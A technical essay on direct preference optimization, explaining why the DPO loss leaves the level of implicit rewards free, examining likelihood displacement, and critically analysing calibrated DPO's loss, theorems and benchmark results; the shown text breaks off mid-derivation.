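# Constraining the absolute level of implicit rewards in preference optimization

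## Why a loss on the reward margin leaves the level free

Preference optimization is the stage of language-model training in which a model learns from comparisons between responses. Each training example holds a prompt, two responses and a label marking one of them as better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced a widely used method, DPO, which computes an implicit reward for each response and trains the model to widen the gap between the two rewards. The loss depends only on this gap, so a model can do well on it while becoming less likely to write the response labeled as better. Many research groups have observed this since 2024, and several have proposed objectives that constrain the level of the rewards as well as the gap. They disagree on what the level should be and how much it matters.

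### From preference pairs to the DPO loss

A language model generates a response one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. The probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ of a whole response $y$ to the prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities assigned to its tokens. This product is tiny for a response of several hundred tokens, so researchers work with its natural logarithm.

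Developers first pretrain a model on a large body of text, then usually fine-tune it on examples of good responses. This second step, supervised fine-tuning, raises the probability of each example. Training on preference pairs comes next. The two responses in a pair may come from the model in training (on-policy data) or from other models or people (off-policy data), and a human rater or a strong language model picks the better one. Researchers write $y_w$ for the chosen response (the winner) and $y_l$ for the rejected one (the loser).

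The usual way to turn such choices into numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that each response has a hidden score, its reward $r(x, y)$, and that the chance of a rater preferring one response to another depends on the difference between their scores:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

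A reward difference of 0 means an even chance, and a difference of 1 means the higher-scoring response wins about 73% of the time. Elo ratings in chess use the same formula. Adding 100 points to every player's rating would not change the prediction for any game, and adding a constant to every reward likewise leaves the predicted preferences unchanged.

Before DPO, the standard recipe was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It fits a separate reward model to the pairs, and then trains the language model, called the policy in this setting, to write responses that earn a high reward. A policy that chases reward without restraint can drift into text on which the reward model is no longer accurate. The recipe therefore charges the policy for moving away from a reference model, a frozen copy that developers usually take at the end of supervised fine-tuning:

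$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The second term contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log \big(\pi(y \mid x) / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over the policy's own responses. This logarithm, the log-ratio of a response, is zero if the policy gives the response the same probability as the reference model does, positive if the probability has risen, and negative if it has fallen. The coefficient β controls how strongly the objective penalizes divergence from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for a summarization task.

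This objective has an exact solution. For one prompt, the quantity to maximize equals $-\beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x)$, where

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}$$

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. Its probabilities are the reference model's, each multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward and divided by the partition function $Z(x)$ so that they sum to one. $Z(x)$ is a sum over every response the model could write, so nobody can compute it for a real language model.

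Rafailov and colleagues found a way round it. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the optimal policy:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Now put this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, and the subtraction removes it. What remains are two log-ratios, which are cheap to compute. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, and taking the negative logarithm of the probability of the observed choice gives the DPO loss for one pair:

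$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Each of the two terms inside the brackets is an implicit reward, $\hat r(x, y)$, equal to β times the log-ratio of a response. Their difference is the margin. The level is how high or low the two rewards are, regardless of the margin.

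What a reward level means depends on how the reference model was made. When the preference pairs came from another model and no fine-tuned copy of that model was available, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tuned their own model on the chosen responses and froze the result as the reference. In that case, an implicit reward of zero on a chosen response corresponds to a likelihood that the fine-tuning had already raised.

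### What a common shift leaves unchanged

Add the same constant $c$ to both implicit rewards. The margin becomes $(\hat r_w + c) - (\hat r_l + c)$, which is the old margin, and the loss does not move. The gradient, which determines how each training step changes the parameters, is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)\, \big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

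The factor $\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)$, which weights the pair in the update, also depends only on the margin. It is 0.5 when the policy and reference model are identical, 0.27 at a margin of 1, and below 0.01 at a margin of 5. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call the result "likelihood underdetermination". If both likelihoods have fallen by the time the margin is wide, the weight is close to zero and the loss does almost nothing to raise them again.

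A worked example with β = 0.1 gives an idea of the range this leaves open. Take three policies that differ in their log-ratios for one and the same pair:

| Log-ratios (chosen, rejected) | Implicit rewards | Margin | Loss | Chosen response, compared with the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2, −8 | +0.2, −0.8 | 1 | 0.313 | about 7 times likelier |
| −10, −20 | −1, −2 | 1 | 0.313 | about 22,000 times less likely |
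| −40, −50 | −4, −5 | 1 | 0.313 | e^40 (about 2 × 10^17) times less likely |

The weight is 0.27 in every row. These policies have the same DPO loss, although the first raises the probability of the chosen response and the last cuts it to a tiny fraction of its original value. The drop in the last row is less extreme than its exponent suggests, because a log-ratio of −40 over a 400-token response means that each token has lost about a tenth of its probability on average.

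Rafailov and colleagues knew about the invariance and treated it as harmless, which it is for a separate reward model. Two reward functions that differ only by a constant for each prompt predict the same preferences. They also lead to the same optimal policy, because the constant cancels when $Z(x)$ normalizes the probabilities. DPO seems even safer at first, because adding a constant $c$ to the implicit reward of every response multiplies every probability by $e^{c/\beta}$, and the probabilities can then sum to one only if $c$ is zero. Rafailov and colleagues use this to prove that exactly one of the reward functions that differ by such constants can be the implicit reward of a real language model.

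That proof covers all the responses to a prompt, but training uses only two of them. If both lose probability, other responses gain it, and the sum is still one. If a prompt had only $N$ possible responses, $N - 1$ independent margins and the rule that probabilities sum to one would fix the level of every reward. A typical preference dataset supplies a single margin for a prompt with an astronomical number of possible responses. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) attributes the problem to the cancellation of $Z(x)$ that made DPO convenient, because it leaves the objective with no incentive to keep the rewards properly normalized.

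Replacing the logistic function with another one still leaves the level free. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) defines a general loss that depends on the two responses only through the gap between their log-probabilities. It covers DPO as well as IPO and SLiC, two well-known alternatives that apply a different function to that gap.

### Three ways to widen a margin

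Rafailov and colleagues describe the DPO gradient as one that raises the likelihood of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. This is the intuitive reading, and the bracket in the gradient formula does have that form. But as D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, point out, it is only one of three outcomes that satisfy the loss:

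- the chosen response becomes likelier and the rejected response less likely;
- both become likelier, the chosen response by more;
- both become less likely, the rejected response by more.

The first row of the table above shows the first outcome, and in the other two rows both responses fall. With log-ratios of +15 and +5, both would rise, and the loss would again be 0.313.

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) show in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* that, to a first approximation, a single small training step never narrows the margin of the pair it uses. The step can still lower the log-probability of the preferred response or raise that of the rejected one, because the two responses share the model's parameters and a change meant for one also affects the other. On TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with summaries, both log-probabilities trend upward in one of their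 training runs and downward in another, and the margin grows in both runs.

Which of these is a problem depends on the pair. In safety training, the rejected response may be harmful, in which case a rise in its likelihood is a failure even if the likelihood of the chosen response rises faster. If a much stronger model or a human expert wrote the chosen response, a fall in its likelihood defeats the purpose of training on it. For pairs sampled from the model being trained, Yuan and colleagues consider the ideal movement unclear.

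Razin and colleagues call the fall in the chosen response's log-probability likelihood displacement. By their definition, it occurs when training reduces the loss but also lowers the average log-probability of the chosen responses in the dataset. They apply the term to individual pairs in the same way. For a single pair, the margin can grow while the chosen response's log-probability falls only if the rejected response's log-probability falls further, so displacement means that both fall. The definition does not depend on where the lost probability goes, and Razin and colleagues allow that it may go to equally good responses.

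Displacement is common. Razin and colleagues cite six papers from 2024 in which both probabilities fell. *Cal-DPO* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) tracked the rewards while training Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset common in this literature. The margin kept growing while the reward of the chosen responses fell below zero. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found that the average log-probability of both responses also dropped on test data for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, so the effect is not confined to training examples. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), the log-ratios of chosen responses for Llama and Qwen models drift further below zero as DPO training continues.

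*ACPO* (2026), a paper on models that handle images as well as text, provides a rough real-world counterpart to the worked example. It compares DPO with a modified objective. DPO ended with a chosen reward of about +2 and a rejected reward of about −25, while the modified objective ended near +10 and −20. The margins are close, at about 27 and 30, but the levels are far apart. *ACPO* counts the DPO run as displacement because the chosen reward rose early in training and then declined. By the definition of Razin and colleagues, however, the chosen responses were not displaced, because their reward was still above zero.

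Researchers disagree on how to handle the free level. Xiao and colleagues would set it directly by giving the chosen response a positive target value and the rejected response a negative one. Others think the target should follow from the fact that probabilities sum to one. Guo and colleagues restore a term of the objective that runs over all responses, including unlabeled ones. Im and colleagues keep the combined probability of the two labeled responses near its value under the reference model.

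D'Oosterlinck and colleagues doubt that the likelihood of the chosen response should move in the same direction for every dataset. A preference label doesn't show whether the chosen response is good, and a model that usually writes answers worth 9 out of 10 may get worse by learning to imitate answers worth 8. They would look at the data before deciding whether the likelihood should rise or fall. Yang and colleagues instead shrink the rejected reward in the loss, giving up some of the margin for a higher chosen likelihood.

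Another option is to leave the level unconstrained. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) cites a theoretical prediction by Rafailov and others (2024) that the log-probability of chosen responses should decrease under DPO. If so, a falling level is not a sign that training has gone wrong. Im and colleagues do constrain the level, but they acknowledge that DPO improves the text a model generates even as the chosen responses become less likely.

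## Matching implicit rewards to target values with calibrated DPO

Xiao and colleagues presented calibrated DPO, or Cal-DPO, at NeurIPS 2024. It adds two terms to the DPO loss. One pulls the implicit reward of the chosen response toward a fixed positive value, and the other pulls the implicit reward of the rejected response toward the matching negative value. A policy that lowers both likelihoods can still achieve a low DPO loss, but the two added terms penalize the shift.

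The argument for such targets comes from the solution to the RLHF objective, in which the optimal policy's log-ratio for each response equals $r(x, y)/\beta - \log Z(x)$. DPO discards these individual values because it uses only the difference between two log-ratios. If a developer knows the rewards, or can guess them well enough, they can set a target for each log-ratio.

A target also gives training a point at which to stop widening the margin. The DPO loss has no such point, because it keeps shrinking as the margin grows. According to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for a popular training library, DPO typically widens the margin by making the rejected response less likely rather than the chosen one more likely. Xiao and colleagues worry most about mathematics and other reasoning tasks, where the chosen response is often a correct solution and training can make the model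 less likely to write it. Their remedy adds one line of code and no new hyperparameter.

### The loss and its stand-in rewards

Write $a$ for the log-ratio of the chosen response and $b$ for that of the rejected one. The Cal-DPO loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Cal-DPO}} = -\log \sigma(a - b) + \left(a - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2 + \left(b + \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

The first term is contrastive, meaning it compares the two responses. It is the DPO loss without β, so its weight on a pair shrinks much sooner as the difference between the log-ratios grows. When the log-ratios differ by 10, DPO at β = 0.1 still gives the pair a weight of 0.27, while Cal-DPO's contrastive term gives it about 0.00005.

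The squared terms come from Xiao and colleagues' definition of a calibrated policy, in which the log-ratio of every response in the dataset equals its true reward divided by β. The implicit reward targets are +1/2 and −1/2 for any value of β. The definition leaves out $\log Z(x)$, so it does not guarantee that a model whose probabilities sum to one can reach the targets.

Most preference datasets record which response won but contain no rewards. Xiao and colleagues therefore assign a reward of 1/2 to every chosen response and −1/2 to every rejected one, and report that this works well in practice. The gap is always 1, whether the two responses are nearly equal in quality or far apart. Centering the rewards on zero is also an assumption, since rewards of 10.5 and 9.5 would predict exactly the same preferences. We can't tell from the labels whether a chosen response deserves a positive reward,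 but even the better of two bad responses gets +1/2.

The UltraFeedback dataset used in the experiments has a GPT-4 score for every response. These scores could have supplied graded targets, but the pseudocode for Cal-DPO takes no scores as input and fixes the targets at ±0.5/β. In another experiment, on movie reviews, Xiao and colleagues treated a classifier's output as the true reward. They do not report comparing targets based on that reward with the fixed targets.

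### Splitting the penalty into level and margin

The two squared errors look like one constraint on each response. A little algebra turns them into one constraint on the level and one on the margin. Let $c = 1/(2\beta)$ and expand:

$$(a - c)^2 + (b + c)^2 = a^2 + b^2 - 2c(a - b) + 2c^2$$

Since $a^2 + b^2$ equals $\tfrac{1}{2}(a + b)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(a - b)^2$, the right-hand side becomes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(a + b)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(a - b - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\right)^2$$

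The first part is zero when the two log-ratios are equal in size and opposite in sign. It is the only part of the whole loss that changes when both log-ratios shift by the same amount. The second part depends only on the margin, and it equals half the IPO loss, $\left(a - b - 1/(2\beta)\right)^2$, with β cut in half. IPO, like DPO, leaves the level free, so only $\tfrac{1}{2}(a + b)^2$ constrains the level in Cal-DPO.

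The three policies that DPO could not tell apart make this concrete. At β = 0.1 the targets are log-ratios of +5 and −5:

| Log-ratios (chosen, rejected) | DPO loss | Level part | Margin part | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2, −8 | 0.313 | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| −10, −20 | 0.313 | 450 | 0 | 450 |
| −40, −50 | 0.313 | 4,050 | 0 | 4,050 |

In all three rows the log-ratios differ by exactly 10, which is $1/\beta$, so the margin part is satisfied and the whole penalty comes from the level. The gradient toward the targets grows in proportion to the distance from them, whereas the gradients of sigmoid-based objectives become much weaker far from the anchor.

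The level part pushes both log-ratios equally in the same direction. In each row the rejected response has fallen below its target of −5, so Cal-DPO pushes its likelihood back up along with the chosen response's. This is sensible if the rejected response is the weaker of two decent answers, but a developer would probably prefer to leave its likelihood where it is if the response contains instructions for something dangerous.

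### How the choice of β changes the objective

Before training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both log-ratios are zero. At β = 0.1, the squared terms then add up to 50 and the contrastive term is 0.69. For each log-ratio, the squared terms contribute a gradient of magnitude $1/\beta$, or 10, while the contrastive term contributes 0.5. The contrastive term moves the value of $a - b$ that minimizes the loss from 10 to about 10.00005. Cal-DPO is therefore much closer to a regression on two fixed targets than to DPO with a correction.

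Smaller values of β make the imbalance greater. In one part of the appendix, Xiao and colleagues say they set β to 0.001 in their experiments, but in another they say they searched over 0.001, 0.002, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.001 the targets are log-ratios of +500 and −500, and the squared terms start at 500,000. A log-ratio of +500 would make the chosen response about $10^{217}$ times likelier than under the reference model.

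Such distant targets also change the balance between level and margin. For the policy with log-ratios of −10 and −20, the margin is already right at β = 0.1, and the penalty pushes both log-ratios up with a force of 30. At β = 0.001 the target difference is 1,000, so the margin part pushes the chosen response up and the rejected response down with a force of 990 each, while the level part still pushes both up with a force of only 30. The net forces are 1,020 up and 960 down. RMSprop, the optimizer that Xiao and colleagues used, rescales gradients by their recent size, so their large values need not cause trouble, but the proportions between the two parts remain the same.

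An early update at β = 0.001 therefore points in nearly the same direction as a DPO update. The main difference is that the push does not fade once the margin is wide. The term that constrains the level contributes little until the log-ratios have moved by hundreds.

Even so, the training curves match what Xiao and colleagues intended. On both UltraFeedback and TL;DR, the reward of the chosen responses keeps rising under Cal-DPO and stays above zero. The small asymmetry may be enough to cause this, or the persistent push on the margin may matter more. Adding only $\tfrac{1}{2}(a + b)^2$ to DPO would help separate these explanations, but the paper doesn't report that experiment.

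The calibrated DPO paper has one ablation, which varies β on four tasks. Smaller values usually gave better results, and Xiao and colleagues explain that a large β keeps the policy too close to the reference model. This fits the formula, because a larger β brings the targets closer to zero. But lowering β also weakens the level part relative to the margin part, so the ablation may show only the benefit of pursuing a very large margin, and nothing about the level.

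### The two theorems

Xiao and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for Cal-DPO. It concerns an idealized version of the loss that averages over all the responses the reference model could write, with their true rewards:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\frac{e^{r/\beta}}{Z} \log \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}} - \frac{r}{\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

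The loss used in training approximates this one if both responses in a pair come from the reference model and β is small. UltraFeedback does not meet the first condition, because its responses come from many different open and proprietary models.

Theorem 1 is about the first term. Minimizing it is the same as minimizing $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \| \pi_\theta)$, the forward KL divergence, which is what ordinary maximum-likelihood training on responses from the optimal policy $\pi^*$ would do. This part of the theorem is correct. Xiao and colleagues add that the gradient differs from the maximum-likelihood gradient, because it contains an extra term that pushes down poor responses. They call this a negative gradient. The extra term is

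$$-\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\right] = -\sum_y \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = -\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

It vanishes because the policy's probabilities always sum to one. The paper's derivation points to the same conclusion, since it shows that the two losses differ only by a constant, which has no gradient. A real contrast does appear in training, where the average covers just two responses. This follows without the theorem, because the squared term for the rejected response pushes its log-ratio down from zero toward a negative target.

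Theorem 2, the more important result, states that the idealized loss is an upper bound on the reverse KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \| \pi^*)$, which RLHF minimizes. Reverse KL averages over the policy's own responses, so it penalizes the policy for writing things that the optimal policy would almost never write. Minimizing it tends to concentrate the model on some of the good responses (mode-seeking behavior), whereas minimizing forward KL spreads probability over all of them. If the bound held, lowering the Cal-DPO loss far enough would force the policy toward the RLHF solution.

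The proof starts from an inequality that does hold:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \| \pi^*) \le \mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \| \pi_\theta) + \tfrac{1}{4} \sum_y \left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}} - \frac{r}{\beta}\right)^2$$

The sum runs over every possible response. In the next line, Xiao and colleagues replace a quarter of this sum with the average of the squared errors under the reference model. A response with a reference probability of $10^{-100}$ has the same weight as any other in the sum but almost none in the average. The average is therefore usually far smaller, and substituting a smaller quantity can invalidate an upper bound. The bound is guaranteed to survive this substitution only if every response has a reference probability of at least 1/4.

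The last line has a similar problem. It replaces the forward KL divergence with the first term of the loss, which is lower by $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \| \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. This constant can be ignored when minimizing the loss, but it affects whether the inequality holds.

The claimed bound can fail even when a prompt has only two possible responses. Suppose both have a reward of zero, so that $\pi^*$ equals the reference model, which gives them probabilities of 0.9999 and 0.0001. For a policy that gives each response a probability of 0.5, the reverse KL divergence is 3.91, but the loss is only 1.18, with 0.69 from the first term and 0.49 from the squared errors. With the sum in place of the average, the right-hand side would be about 19 and the inequality would hold.

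The policy in this example produces, half the time, a response that the reference model almost never wrote, and an average over the reference model's responses barely reflects the change. The gap in the proof therefore concerns the danger that Xiao and colleagues describe in their introduction, which is drift toward unfamiliar responses. It also removes the support for their inference from Theorem 2 that Cal-DPO and RLHF reach the same optimal policy with enough data. The loss may still be a good one to train with, but the evidence for that has to come from the experiments.

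### Benchmark results on UltraFeedback

For the main experiment, Xiao and colleagues started from Zephyr-7b-sft, a version of Zephyr trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The preference data covered about 64,000 prompts with four responses each, which GPT-4 had scored on criteria such as helpfulness and honesty. The response with the highest mean score became the chosen response, and one of the other three, picked at random, became the rejected one.

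The benchmarks include IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit formatting instructions; GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems; and MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. MMLU-Pro, BBH, GPQA and ARC test knowledge and reasoning. SLiC is a margin loss that stops widening the margin once it is large enough, and CPO is a DPO variant with an extra term that raises the likelihood of the chosen response.

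| Method | IFEval | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU-Pro | BBH | GPQA | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 3.21 | 28.13 | 2.04 | 27.64 | 41.09 | 29.36 | 58.28 |
| DPO | 10.49 | 21.76 | 1.36 | 26.73 | 43.27 | 28.44 | 61.26 |
| IPO | 11.52 | 27.14 | 1.25 | 25.87 | 40.59 | 28.15 | 60.84 |
| SLiC | 12.45 | 33.74 | 1.38 | 26.52 | 42.33 | 27.93 | 55.38 |
| CPO | 13.32 | 33.06 | 2.15 | 27.04 | 42.05 | 28.45 | 57.00 |
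| Cal-DPO | 21.72 | 34.87 | 2.42 | 28.38 | 43.55 | 29.78 | 63.23 |

Cal-DPO has the best score on all seven. The GSM8K results fit the method's motivation especially well, because DPO lowered the model's score by more than 6 points, while Cal-DPO raised it by almost 7. Xiao and colleagues attribute the gains in mathematics to calibration, arguing that the chosen responses there are very likely correct. UltraFeedback supports that premise only indirectly, since GPT-4 rated its responses for general quality and each chosen response is just the best of four.

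That explanation does not easily account for SLiC's score in the same column. SLiC, as Xiao and colleagues define it, depends only on the margin and does not fix the level, yet it reaches 33.74, recovering about 12 of the 13 points that separate DPO from Cal-DPO. Most of the gain on GSM8K may come from no longer pushing pairs apart once their margin is wide enough, and Cal-DPO also has a margin target.

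On MATH, Xiao and colleagues report a relative gain of 12.5% over the best baseline, but the absolute gain is only 0.27 points, from 2.15 to 2.42. Cal-DPO solves about one more problem in every hundred than DPO does, and it still fails on more than 97. The tables have no error bars, so the 0.27-point difference is hard to interpret.

IFEval shows the largest gain, 63.1% over the best baseline, but all the models score low on it. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) reports an overall IFEval score of 25.25 for Qwen2.5-0.5B after DPO on UltraFeedback, though that model has about one-fourteenth as many parameters as Zephyr. The comparison is rough because the base models differ and the scoring may too, but it suggests that something other than ability, perhaps the prompt format, lowered Zephyr's scores. The size of the gain may therefore not carry over to other models.

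*Rethinking DPO* also reports results for simpler ways of keeping the chosen response's likelihood high. DPO+NLL adds a term that rewards a high likelihood for the chosen response, and DPOP adds a penalty when that likelihood falls below its reference value. With Qwen2.5-7B, DPO+NLL raised the overall IFEval score from 72.73 to 73.53. On GSM8K, the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored 27.45 with DPO, 29.04 with DPOP and 26.91 with DPO+NLL. These differences are much smaller than those in the Cal-DPO table, and DPO+NLL did worse than DPO on GSM8K.

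### Win rates and movie reviews

A second set of experiments used human preferences. Xiao and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8b, an older, smaller model, on TL;DR summaries and on Anthropic-HH, a collection of 170,000 dialogues labeled for helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 compared each model's outputs with those of the SFT model and with the chosen responses in the dataset. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won.

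| Method | TL;DR, against SFT | TL;DR, against chosen | HH, against SFT | HH, against chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.22 | 57.58 | 69.32 | 59.35 |
| IPO | 72.17 | 56.51 | 63.19 | 55.12 |
| SLiC | 68.61 | 55.72 | 65.52 | 57.71 |
| CPO | 73.13 | 58.89 | 72.30 | 63.39 |
| DPOP | 72.95 | 58.82 | 68.77 | 57.91 |
| DPO+NLL | 69.37 | 55.26 | 65.34 | 55.28 |
| Cal-DPO | 75.61 | 59.37 | 73.52 | 64.61 |

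Cal-DPO leads again, but by less than on the benchmarks. Xiao and colleagues write that it wins "at least 60%" of comparisons with the chosen responses, but the TL;DR figure is 59.37%. Its lead over CPO in that column is 0.48 points, which would take tens of thousands of independent comparisons to distinguish from chance. DPO+NLL directly rewards a higher likelihood for the chosen response, yet it does worse than plain DPO in all four columns, so Cal-DPO's advantage here probably comes from more than a rise in that likelihood.

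In the appendix's sample outputs, one DPO summary ends in the word "cough" repeated over and over, and a DPO answer about pet lifespans first gives hamsters two to four years and then, twice, around ten. Cal-DPO's versions have no such repetition. Xiao and colleagues selected these outputs, so the examples don't show how common such failures are. The failures may also mean that the DPO baseline was trained badly.

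The movie-review experiment offers a cleaner measure because a classifier rather than a chatbot scores each completion. GPT-2 Large had to continue the opening of a review in a positive tone. Cal-DPO reached an average reward of 0.645, compared with 0.617 for DPO, 0.627 for DPO+NLL, 0.632 for DPOP and 0.539 for the SFT model. It also had the lowest perplexity, 32.31 against 34.21 for DPO, which means its text was more predictable under GPT-2. Cal-DPO comes first here too, though with a small model and on a narrow task.

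### Calibrating IPO and SLiC

The two squared errors can also be added to other losses, and Xiao and colleagues tested this with IPO and SLiC on Anthropic-HH. Against the chosen responses, IPO's win rate rose from 57.3% to 62.2% and SLiC's from 56.2% to 61.7%. Against the SFT model, the gains were 3.8 and 3.2 points.

These comparisons nearly isolate the effect of the level, since IPO already has a finite margin target. But the added penalty changes that target. IPO's target for the difference between the log-ratios is $1/(2\beta)$, the penalty's is $1/\beta$, and the combined loss is smallest at $2/(3\beta)$. Cal-IPO's target margin is therefore a third larger than IPO's, which may explain some of its gain. SLiC's loss stops favoring larger margins at $1/\beta$, so its calibrated version keeps the same threshold, but the squared errors push the margin toward it far more strongly than SLiC's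 loss does.

The uncalibrated scores indicate how noisy the results are. IPO wins 63.19% of comparisons with the SFT model in the table of win rates, but 68.3% in the chart that introduces Cal-IPO, on the same dataset. Xiao and colleagues do not explain the difference, which is larger than the gain from calibrating IPO on that measure. The Cal-SLiC and Cal-DPO loss functions are nearly the same at any given β, because the squared errors dominate both. Yet Cal-DPO scores about three points higher against the chosen responses, so either the two runs used different settings or results vary by that much between runs.

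### Later tests and a successor

Independent tests of Cal-DPO are hard to find. Later comparisons of other losses suggest that a method's rank depends on the model it starts from. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reran DPO variants on base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. IPO performed well on MATH and GPQA with the instruction-tuned models, whereas it had the lowest MATH score in the Cal-DPO experiments. Cal-DPO won every comparison in those experiments, but they used only one 7-billion-parameter model, so they are weak evidence of how it would rank with other starting models.

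Results also depend on the judge. *LSC-DPO* (2026) took Llama-3-8B checkpoints from the study that introduced SimPO, another preference-optimization method, and re-evaluated them on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of open-ended prompts. With GPT-4.1 as judge, every preference-trained model scored below the SFT model, although the same methods had beaten it on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench. The SimPO study did not include Cal-DPO, but Cal-DPO's win rates on summaries and dialogues come from a single GPT-4 version, gpt-4-0314, and nobody has shown that they would hold with a newer judge.

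*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) also trains each response toward its own target, but restores the partition function. It replaces the raw reward with a quantile, the share of the reference model's responses that score lower. Quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the partition function has the closed form $Z = \beta(e^{1/\beta} - 1)$. At β = 0.1, $\log Z$ is about 7.7, so the target log-ratio is +2.3 for the best response the reference model could write and −2.7 for a response of median quality. Cal-DPO's target would be +5 for either response if it had won its pair.

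## Which reward levels total probability allows

At β = 0.1, Cal-DPO trains the chosen response toward a log-ratio of +5 and the rejected response toward −5. A language model can have those log-ratios only if the probabilities of all its responses to the prompt still sum to one. The second term of the optimal log-ratio, $r/\beta - \log Z(x)$, accounts for this constraint. Xiao and colleagues include that term in their reward formula but omit it from their definition of calibration, so the definition is correct only when $Z(x) = 1$.

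Subtracting $\beta \log Z(x)$ from the reward of every response to a prompt makes the partition function $Z(x)$ exactly 1 and leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. Omitting $\log Z(x)$ would therefore be harmless if the rewards were centered this way. But Cal-DPO's stand-in rewards of ±1/2 are centered at 0 for every prompt, and nothing ensures that this center makes $Z(x)$ equal 1.

### A ceiling on the average log-ratio

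Suppose we sample responses from the reference model and average their log-ratios under the trained policy. The result is a negative KL divergence:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big) \le 0$$

A response's log-ratio is its log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference model. Averaged over the reference model's own responses, the log-ratio is zero if the two models are identical and negative otherwise. Training that moves the policy away from the reference model therefore lowers the average log-probability of those responses. For example, if a prompt has two possible responses and training moves their probabilities from 0.5 each to 0.9 and 0.1, the log-ratios are +0.59 and −1.61, and the average is −0.51. The log-ratio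 of a response that starts at 0.5 can rise to at most 0.69, because its probability cannot exceed one, but it can fall without limit.

This rules out Cal-DPO's targets when both responses in every pair come from the reference model. The targets, +5 and −5, average zero, so a policy that met them on all possible pairs would have an average log-ratio of zero. Only a policy identical to the reference model has that average, and all its log-ratios are zero.

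The average log-ratio on the chosen responses also has a ceiling. If raters always pick the better of two samples, a response at quantile $q$ of the reference model's output appears among the chosen responses $2q$ times as often as the reference model generates it. A policy that reproduces this distribution exactly has the highest possible average log-probability on the chosen responses, and its average log-ratio on them is $\log 2 - 1/2$, or about +0.19. Rating errors lower the ceiling, and picking the best of six samples instead of the best of two raises it to +0.96, which is still far below +5.

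### How log Z shifts the targets

An invented prompt gives an idea of the size of the correction. The figures are arithmetic from the formulas above and do not come from any paper. Let half the reference model's probability fall on responses worth +1/2 and half on responses worth −1/2, with β = 0.1. Then

$$Z = \tfrac{1}{2} e^{5} + \tfrac{1}{2} e^{-5} \approx 74.2, \qquad \log Z \approx 4.31$$

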